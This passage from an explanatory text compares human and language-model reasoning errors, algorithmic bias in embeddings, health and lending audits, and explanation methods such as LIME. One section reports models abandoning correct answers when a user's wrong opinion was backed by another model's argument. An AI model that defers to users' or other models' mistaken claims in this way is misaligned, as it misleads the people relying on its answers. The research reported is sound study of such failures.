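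*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 was only repeating famous examples by giving it 150 new puzzles built like the three originals. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 answered $160. A late version of GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to 87 per cent of the new puzzles and the correct answer to 5 per cent. It also accepted the false assumption in 72 per cent of 50 questions like the one about Moses, such as a question about where a whale's gills are. When asked separately, it correctly answered questions about the facts needed to spot every one of these false assumptions.

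Hagendorff and Fabi then removed the phrases they suspected of causing the errors. In the bat-and-ball type of puzzle, the phrase "more than" tempts people to subtract. Without it, GPT-3 answered every puzzle correctly. In another type, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. People tend to answer 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. Without the word "doubles", GPT-3 got 98 per cent of these right. The same phrases trigger the same wrong answers in people and in GPT-3. This is better evidence of a common cause than matching answers alone, but removing the phrases also makes the puzzles easier, which could help a solver that had been failing for a different reason.

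The models' resemblance to people was temporary. GPT-1, GPT-2 and other early models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. Intuitive errors became common in larger models, reaching 63 per cent of answers for Meta's LLaMA and about 85 per cent for the last versions of GPT-3. They then nearly vanished in ChatGPT, which answered 79.5 per cent of all 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4, which answered 97 per cent correctly. ChatGPT still gave many wrong answers to the lily-pad type of question, but 38 per cent of its answers to that type were wrong in ways that people's usually aren't.

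In 2024, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi also found many errors that didn't follow a human pattern. According to *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), the models in that study often made arithmetic mistakes, or reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that didn't follow. The studies tested different models on different tasks, so both findings can be true.

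### Famous problems in disguise

When Avena and colleagues repeated the classic tests on recent commercial models, the models no longer made the old errors. They suspected that the models recognised the questions, so they wrote or reworded 20 probability problems on which intuition misleads, and added 50 ordinary textbook exercises for comparison. They tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

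Average accuracy was 96 per cent on the textbook exercises and 59 per cent on the misleading problems. The 59 per cent average understates what the best systems can do, because half of the configurations had no reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 84 per cent, and newer models have come out since the test in June 2026. The models were almost perfect on well-known paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent when the same mathematics came with a different story. Some models still recognised the original paradox, so the true effect may be larger.

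One of the puzzles reverses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the new version, one of the two sheep is valuable, and the contestant wants it instead of the car. The host, who doesn't know this, again opens another door to reveal a sheep, and it is the ordinary one.

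In six games, the contestant would on average pick each of the three prizes twice. When she picks the valuable sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. When she picks the ordinary sheep, he has to reveal the valuable one, so those two games don't fit the story. When she picks the car, he reveals the ordinary sheep in one of the two games, on average. That leaves three games that fit, and she has the valuable sheep in two of them. She should therefore stay, but several models told her to switch.

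A person new to the original Monty Hall problem usually thinks that switching makes no difference, so the models' mistake here isn't the usual human fallacy. It looks more like the mistake of someone who has memorised the famous answer and applies it too widely. Avena and colleagues scored only whether answers were right and had no human participants. Their results therefore show that models also have trouble with problems chosen to mislead people, but not that models and people give the same wrong answers.

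### Preferences and beliefs move in opposite directions

The classic errors have faded, but Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that whether models grow more rational as they improve depends on the kind of question. They asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. The models came out between 2022 and 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and are all now several generations old.

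Six of the questions were about preferences. In one, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In a separate scenario, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both scenarios, the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble to avoid the loss in the second. Under expected-utility theory, the economist's standard of rational choice, the description shouldn't change the choice.

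The other ten questions were about beliefs and tested for base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, overconfidence and similar errors. The largest models gave human-like answers to many of the preference questions but rational answers to most of the belief questions.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like, irrational answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
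|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These four models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a preference question as people do, and 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Larger models also gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions than smaller models of the same generation, although the difference on preference questions could be due to chance.

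This evidence is weaker than the 100 repetitions suggest, because a model usually gave the same answer to a question every time. The result for preferences therefore depends on six questions. The two kinds of "irrational" answer also aren't equally bad. Neglecting a base rate is an error about the world, while disliking losses is a taste that conflicts with the theory. Bini and colleagues conjecture that models pick up such tastes from training on people's ratings of their answers, and that more data and computing power help models find the right answer where there is one.

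At least one error of belief got worse in a newer model. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) describes experiments by Blakeley McShane, David Gal and Adam Duhachek on the *p-value*, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. By convention, scientists call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The researchers told ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about a study in which one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and another lived 7.5, and asked for the most accurate summary. The models nearly always answered that the first group had lived longer when the p-value was 0.049, but did so much less often when it was 0.051, even though the evidence was practically the same. Academic researchers had made the same mistake in earlier studies.

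Including a warning from the American Statistical Association in the prompt didn't remove the error, and a newer version of ChatGPT that reasoned in steps treated 0.05 as an even sharper cutoff. McShane speculates that newer models imitate people better. The training text may explain why this error persisted while the bat-and-ball error faded. Most discussions of the bat and the ball give the right answer, but many scientific papers treat 0.05 as the boundary between an effect and no effect.

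### Biased medical recommendations

Errors of this kind can affect real decisions. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on medical cases designed to reveal ten biases. Each case had two versions that should have led to the same judgement, and the models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians.

GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75 per cent of answers when the case gave the chance of survival, but in 12 per cent when it gave the equivalent chance of death. It always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when a case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but did so 26 per cent of the time when the case opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. It rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85 per cent of answers when the patient later died, and never when the patient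 recovered. However, it showed no base-rate neglect, correctly allowing for false positives on a virus test 94 per cent of the time in one version and 93 per cent in the other.

Wang and Redelmeier report that the biases were generally larger than those of practising clinicians in earlier research. According to Petrova's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025), the gap between the two versions of the surgery case was 63 percentage points for GPT-4 and 34 points for doctors. The doctors' figure comes from older studies that asked a similar but not identical question.

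The larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean that the wording affects each decision more strongly. Some doctors would recommend surgery however it is described, and others never would, which limits how far a group's average can move. The 500 imaginary clinicians were all the same model, and their specialty or experience made little difference to their answers. A change in wording that sways some doctors could therefore sway nearly all of the imaginary clinicians.

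Petrova reports that Gemini showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case and that some of its biases were the opposite of people's. For example, pressure to order a test made it less likely to order one. The difference between Gemini and GPT-4, both from 2023, is a reason not to assume that newer models share GPT-4's biases.

### Fitting programs to wrong answers

Questions that psychologists chose for their effect on people can reveal only known human errors. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, avoided this limit by studying puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which have an enormous number of possible wrong answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a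 new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People's most frequent wrong answer coloured a different shape red. The correct rule can be written as a short program, with one line that finds the least common shape. If that line finds the rightmost shape instead, the program produces exactly this wrong answer. The edited program also gives the right result for the first two examples, but not for the third. People who gave this answer may have noticed that the red shape was the rightmost in the first two examples and not checked the third.

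LeGris and colleagues automated this kind of analysis. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model the correct program and the wrong grid, and asked it to change at most eight lines so that the program would produce that grid. They collected 15 proposals for each answer. They then ruled out proposals that merely sounded plausible by running every edited program and keeping only those whose output matched the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

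The human answers came from an existing collection of responses from more than 1,700 people. After removing blank grids, copies of the puzzle and answers that looked like misplaced clicks, the researchers had 7,402 wrong attempts. Their programs reproduced 49 per cent of these, with fewer than three edits on average. The researchers also tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, on the half of the puzzles for which people had written the correct programs. These changes reproduced 26 per cent of the wrong attempts on those puzzles, while the main method reproduced 52 per cent. Many human errors are thus a few changes away from the correct rule, though often more than one.

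The same method worked on two models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3.5-27B solved more of the puzzles than people do, who average about 60 per cent on a first attempt. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-120B at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Model and reasoning effort | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of the rule | Errors from choosing the wrong feature |
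|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 52% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 54% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 59% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 63% | 29% | 43% |

People and models shared three habits. One was to settle on rules that were too simple. The editing procedure could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers measured how much it shortened programs when the target was the correct answer, as a baseline. On the puzzles with human-written programs, it shortened them by 5 per cent for correct answers and 19 per cent for people's wrong answers. It also shortened programs more for the models' wrong answers, most of all at the lowest reasoning effort.

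Another habit was to accept a rule that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for 21 per cent of the human errors that the method reproduced. For the models, the share ranged from 20 per cent for GPT-OSS at low effort to 40 per cent for Qwen. In a further 2 per cent of these human errors, the rule fitted every example but gave a different answer to the final grid than the intended rule did. These people had arguably done nothing wrong, because the examples allowed both rules.

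The most common error among both people and models was to apply the right operation to the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45 per cent of the reproduced human errors and 43 to 64 per cent of the models' errors.

Despite these habits, people and models mostly struggled with different puzzles. The researchers ranked 400 puzzles by how often each group solved them, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model settings themselves. Three of the four settings use the same model, which guarantees some of that agreement. There is also no measure of how well one group of people would predict another, so part of the gap may be noise. Still, the result resembles the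 low error consistency on most image tests, where networks also failed more like one another than like people.

The errors also differed in detail. Programs fitted to the models' errors added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10 to 16 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for programs fitted to people's errors. People more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to use such differences to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. Given one of each, the classifiers would pick out the model's error 65 to 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. For the two settings that solved more puzzles than people, the figure was 57 to 63 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. This may be because stronger models make errors more like people's, or because those two settings produced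 fewer errors to compare.

LeGris and colleagues caution that a fitted program describes a rule that someone may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. Several programs can also produce the same wrong grid. In one of their examples, the task is to turn single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour, and the wrong answer leaves the centre of each square in its old colour. The grid would look the same whether the solver recoloured only the cells around the centre or drew a ring and forgot to fill it in.

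The findings also cover only the errors that the method could reproduce. Since edits never lengthened a program, people who invented overly elaborate rules are probably missing from the sample, which would exaggerate the preference for simple rules. A language model sorted the errors into types, and in a test on 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure identified the type correctly 76 per cent of the time at best.

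### Why the errors resemble each other

The simplest explanation is that language models imitate the mistakes in the human writing they learn from. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) points out that training on people's ratings can add more, because the raters have biases too. Imitation accounts well for the mistake about p-values, which is common in the scientific literature, and it could account for the framing effect in medicine. It also explains why models go wrong on altered versions of famous problems, where the familiar answer no longer applies. It is less convincing for the grid puzzles, because people have written very little that would teach a model the wrong answers.

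A second explanation is that people and models both have limited resources. Checking every rule against every example takes effort, so a solver may stop at one that seems good enough, which psychologists call *satisficing*. The best evidence is the experiment with GPT-OSS, because it varied the model's reasoning effort while keeping its weights, and so everything it had learned from human text, the same. With less effort, the model's mistaken rules became simpler but not more like people's. Fewer of them fitted even some of the examples, and the classifiers distinguished the errors at low and medium effort from people's more easily. Limited effort can therefore explain why wrong rules are simple, but not which one a solver chooses.

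The resemblance may also come from the tasks themselves. In the puzzle with the red shape, the rightmost shape is the correct choice in two of the three examples. Any solver that prefers simple rules could fall into that trap, even one otherwise unlike a person. But if such traps were the whole explanation, people and models should find much the same puzzles hard, and they don't. A program that searches mechanically through possible rules, from the simplest upwards, would be a useful comparison. Because it would have read no human text, any human-like errors it made would have to come from the task or from the preference for simple rules.

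Some biases that look human may instead come from the design of the network. In most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it, and Song and colleagues cite evidence that this favours some positions in a text regardless of what the training data contained. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models from 2024 chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. People are also sensitive to order, but they don't read through a network of this design, so the cause is probably different.

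Errors that people don't make help to show whether a model shares human habits of reasoning or imitates text. A model with human habits of reasoning should go wrong mainly where people do. GPT-3 gave a 20 per cent probability for a black cab in a city without black cabs, and advised switching doors when the valuable prize was a sheep. Both errors suggest that it had learned what answers to such questions usually look like, which fits imitation better than shared reasoning.

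In another test, Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each problem and presented it as the user's opinion. When they supported it with an argument based on typical human fallacies, the models' accuracy fell by 7 per cent on average. When they used an argument that another model had produced while getting the same problem wrong, accuracy fell by 34 per cent. The second kind of argument may simply have been better written, since it came from the strongest model that had failed on that problem. But the result suggests that a model checking another model's work may accept mistakes it would have rejected from a person.

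## Bias learned from human records

*Algorithmic bias*, meaning systematic and unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people, is the usual example of an error that machines share with human intuition. It arises mainly when a model learns associations from human text, as language models seem to have learned some reasoning fallacies, or when its designers train it to predict a flawed stand-in for what they want to know. In the second case, even a very accurate model can be unfair.

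### Associations absorbed from text

Psychologists measure automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which a participant sorts words by pressing one of two keys. People are usually faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and the difference in speed is the test's measure of how closely they link the ideas. Many people who hold egalitarian views are also faster when unpleasant words share a key with a marginalised group.

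Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the test to *word embeddings*, a forerunner of today's language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of about 300 numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, here 840 billion words from the web. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

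For any word w, let s(w) be its average cosine with a set of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a set of unpleasant ones. Then, for flowers and insects,

effect size = (mean s of flowers − mean s of insects) / (standard deviation of s over all flowers and insects).

If two flowers had s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two insects had values of −0.02 and −0.06, the means would differ by 0.12. The standard deviation would be about 0.063, which gives an effect size of 1.9 out of a maximum of 2.

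Caliskan and colleagues tested a word embedding for associations previously found in people. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 (1.35 in the original experiment on people). Names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41 (1.17 in people). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. The embedding reproduced every human association they tested, but the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because the human figures describe variation among people and the embedding figures describe variation among words.

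Some of the embedding's associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of each occupation's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. Even an accurate association between nursing and women can lead to unfair treatment of a man who applies to be a nurse.

People may acquire their associations in a similar way. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) points out that many of the same pairings occur in children's books, television shows and speech to children. If people learn stereotypes from such patterns, this bias has the same cause in people and models, which would support claim 2 better than most of the evidence from images does. But people also write the text, so their prejudices could cause the patterns as much as result from them.

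Companies now train language models not to express prejudice, and the models often pass direct tests. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions that invite a stereotype but lack the information for an answer. In 98 per cent of cases, it correctly replied that it couldn't tell. They then used an indirect test, asking models to write one of two names or group labels after each word in a list. To calculate the bias score, they took the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype, added the two shares and subtracted 1. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

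In one typical reply, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences or mathematics. The bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

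The word test requires a model to put a label after every word, so the model may be guessing, with stereotypes as its only clue. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked models to make decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one as an executive and the other as a secretary. It more often recommended the White candidate as the executive. Biases were weaker in decisions than in word associations, but they also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

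Later tests found similar associations in newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average bias score of 0.38 on medical topics, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models may simply have learned the stereotypes better. A model that has learned a stereotype can also recognise it. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairings after only a prompt to reconsider.

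Letting a model reason before it answers can greatly reduce its measured bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning, which scored 0.41, and o3 with reasoning, which scored 0.13. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

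Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near words for bad things and "restore" near words for good ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, some models, when they reason, apply what they learned in training about treating social groups fairly. Apsel and Jones caution that such models may still be biased in ways the test doesn't detect.

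### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. To choose the patients, many use commercial software that predicts who will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically for the extra care. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

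The software didn't use race as an input. It was biased because its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Likely reasons include poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and distrust of the health system or discrimination within it.

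The score was fair as a prediction of cost. Among patients in the top 5 per cent, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A better prediction of cost would not have helped, since costs understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

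The software's scores reflected a human pattern because its data recorded the results of unequal care, and any accurate forecast of patients' medical costs would reflect it too. A clerk who ranked patients by their medical bills would have produced much the same bias using a rule anyone can read, so this error has little to do with intuition or neural networks.

### One refusal against two thousand decisions

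Finding a bias is different from identifying a biased decision, but people who make the argument about unexplained errors tend to confuse the two. Suppose a bank's network decides 2,000 loan applications from two equally large groups, A and B. An auditor separately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and counts the approvals.

| Estimated chance of repaying | Group A approved | Group B approved |
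|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 360 of 400 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 50 to 80% | 240 of 400 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Below 50% | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All applicants | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

Part of the 26-point gap in the last row exists because fewer applicants in group B are likely to repay. Comparing the groups within each row removes that difference. If the bank had approved group B at group A's rate in every row, it would have approved 460 people in group B instead of 360, so unequal treatment accounts for about 100 of the group's 640 refusals.

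But the table doesn't show who those 100 people are. In the middle row, the bank refused 240 applicants from group B, and at group A's rate it would have refused 160 of them anyway. If the bias only ever added refusals, there is a one-in-three chance that a particular woman among the 240 was one of the extra 80. Her own file may contain nothing unusual, so the bias is hard to see in her case even though it is unmistakable across 2,000 cases.

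Human decisions can also be audited in this way if someone has recorded them. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the White people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. Jung and colleagues used the first two years of records to estimate the chance that each person stopped in the last two years was carrying a weapon. Among people with the same estimated risk, officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black or Hispanic people than White people. The estimates are imperfect because nobody knows how many of the people officers didn't frisk had weapons, but the gap would remain large even if the estimates were off by half the average risk.

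With a learned system, an auditor can also look for the source of a bias. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for finding where an embedding's biases come from. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the health model on the same data with different targets. When the target was cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring patients were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second version was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent, but otherwise the versions performed similarly.

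Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but their judgement corrected much less of the bias than the new model would have. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those the new model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9 per cent.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

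Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. They imagine a property company that has hired few women. Its managers say they value work experience, which male applicants have more of. Lawyers for a rejected applicant suspect the managers came up with this reason afterwards. The managers might be lying, or might not know what swayed them, and the court has no way to find out.

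If the company had used an algorithm, the lawyers could ask for the program that scores applicants, the procedure that trained it and the data. Experts could change an applicant's gender and see whether the score moved. Suppose the score doesn't move, but they discover that the company trained the program to predict sales in an employee's first year, a target that puts women at a disadvantage. They retrain it to predict sales over two years, and the disadvantage disappears with little effect on the company's total sales. The company would then struggle to justify its original choice. Nobody in this example has to understand the program's internal workings, because the evidence comes from its inputs, outputs and target.

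The health study supports this case, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause by examining the software's target and confirmed it by changing that target. They could do this because they had access to the software's inputs, outputs and target. Most commercial systems are proprietary, so outsiders can often document a disparity but only guess at its cause. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that their argument fails without access. They want the law to require companies to keep the training data and every component of the system for inspection, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect.

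Stand-ins for group membership, called *proxies*, cause a different problem. Changing an applicant's recorded race reveals nothing if the program never uses race, but home postcodes in a segregated city carry much of the same information. Comparing applicants only with others from the same postcode may hide the bias, but ignoring postcodes may discard a legitimate reason for the decision. In the police data, adjusting for everything the officers had recorded shrank the gap in frisks to 3 or 4 points. One of the recorded reasons, "furtive movements", hardly predicted weapons, and officers noted it more often for some racial groups than for others.

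Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each fact only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. This works only if the auditor chooses the right outcome. An auditor who chose future cost would have found almost nothing wrong with the health software.

Deleting group membership and its proxies from the data doesn't always fix the bias either. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose recommendation letters understate the ability of students from one racial group. A program can learn to correct for this only if its data indicate which students belong to that group.

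People also disagree about what a fair result would be. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that compares four popular definitions. The first requires the system to ignore group membership, and the second requires similar approval rates for every group. The third requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay a loan, and the fourth requires similar treatment of similar individuals. American employment regulators use a loose form of the second, under which no group's acceptance rate should be below 80 per cent of the highest group's.

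In the loan table, group B's approval rate is 58 per cent of group A's. If the bank treated applicants alike when they had the same chance of repaying, group B's approval rate would rise to 46 per cent. That is only 74 per cent of group A's rate, so the bank would still fail the 80 per cent rule without the unequal treatment. To pass, it would have to approve some applicants in group B whom it would refuse in group A, or refuse more applicants in group A.

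Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in having to make this choice openly, because with an algorithm people can calculate what they would give up under each definition. The calculation doesn't determine which definition they should adopt. Loan officers who rely on intuition face the same conflict, but usually have no figures to show how they have resolved it.

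## Why a single decision of a neural network is hard to explain

An audit of two thousand loans can prove that a bank treats a group unfairly, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. According to claim 3, a learned system can't show her the reasons either. This is about half right for neural networks. Researchers can answer many precise questions about a single decision, such as whether a smaller debt would have reversed it. General-purpose summaries of a network's reasons have done much worse in tests, and tracing its internal steps is still slow and incomplete.

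### What people mean by "inscrutable"

People who call a decision inscrutable may mean any of four problems. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes them by extending an earlier classification by Jenna Burrell. A bank may keep its model secret, or it may publish code that its customers lack the training to read. These two problems are older than learned systems. Disclosure would end the secrecy, and an expert could read the code for the customers.

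A model can also be too large to follow. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word "inscrutable" for models whose rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head what the model would do with a given input. Working out the output is easiest when there are few inputs and when the output changes steadily, in one direction and without jumps, as an input rises. A patient person could do it for the loan network, which has three inputs and eight weights. AlexNet, the image network from 2012, has more than 60 million weights.

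Finally, a person may understand a rule without seeing why it works. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagines marketers who know which shoes to advertise to someone from the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a real case from Dhruv Batra's research group, which built a network that answers questions about a picture by processing one small patch at a time. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed there, without processing the window. It apparently did this because the windows with drapes in its training pictures were mostly in bedrooms.

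A simpler description helps when a model is too large to understand, but not when its rule is already simple and seems absurd. Requiring models to use causes instead of correlations wouldn't help much either, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as unexpected. Selbst and Barocas point out that people usually judge a disclosed rule by whether it feels relevant, so the explanation still depends on human intuition. For rules that defy intuition, they want developers to document how they built the model and what alternatives they rejected.

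### Why the weights are not enough

The loan network refused an applicant who spends half her income on debt repayments, missed one payment last year and has worked in her job for eight years. Before the S-shaped step, her score is −0.4, and she needs a score above 0. The table shows her score and the scores of three people who differ from her only in debts or missed payments.

| Applicant | Score | Estimated chance of repayment |
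|---|---|---|
| As she is | −0.4 | 40% |
| Same, with no missed payment | 1.6 | 83% |
| Same, with no debts | 1.6 | 83% |
| Same, with neither | 2.4 | 92% |

Removing the missed payment adds 2 to the score, and so does removing the debts. But removing both adds only 2.8, because the sum in unit A then falls below zero and the unit outputs 0. The effect of her debts therefore depends on whether she missed a payment, so no single number measures how much the debts counted.

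The question "why was she refused?" is also incomplete until someone specifies whom to compare her with. If she is compared with an applicant who missed no payments, the reason is her missed payment. If she is compared with someone who got the loan after ten years in the same job, the reason is that she has worked two years fewer. Both answers are true. This difficulty is easy to miss in the bank's written rules, because a rule such as "refuse anyone above 40 per cent" already includes the comparison.

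In a large network, the steps between input and output usually have no names either. As Smolensky described, a concept may be a pattern across many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that understanding AlexNet would require some understanding of all 60 million weights. Anyone with the model file can read the weights and repeat every calculation, but that doesn't explain a decision in terms of recognizable things such as dogs or lawns.

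### Fitting a simple formula around one case

For people similar to the refused applicant, the loan network reduces exactly to a short formula:

score = 4.5 × (decades in the job) − 4 × (share of income spent on debts) − 2 × (missed payments).

It holds as long as both units have positive sums. A customer could follow this formula even if she knew nothing about units. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that finds an approximate formula of this kind for any model, without using its weights. For a picture, it works like this:

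1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
4. Choose a small number of patches, perhaps ten, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the probability from which of them are visible. Copies that are closer to the original count for more.

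The explanation is the patches with the largest weights, or the words if the input is text. LIME finds the formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the model f near the case, π sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with its distance from the original, and Ω penalises complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's explanations on models they had trained to classify reviews using at most ten words from any review. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90 per cent of them. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

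Another classifier distinguished internet posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME revealed a fault that the usual accuracy test had not detected. The classifier relied partly on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57 per cent on ordinary websites about the two subjects. Training it without many of these words lowered its accuracy to 89 per cent on the original posts but raised it to 69 per cent on the websites.

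These results are good evidence that LIME can expose a crude fault that people will recognise. They are weaker evidence about decisions that depend on subtle combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can show why, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case, no weighted sum will imitate it well. The formula for the loan network also fails further from the case, so someone has to decide which cases count as near. For the applicant without debts or missed payments, it predicts a score of 3.6, but the true score is 2.4.

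Someone also has to decide whether to imitate the probability or the score before the S-shaped step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a weighted sum can produce any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Imitating the score avoids this problem, but then the weights describe changes in the score rather than in the chance of repayment, which the bank acts on.

### Dividing the credit

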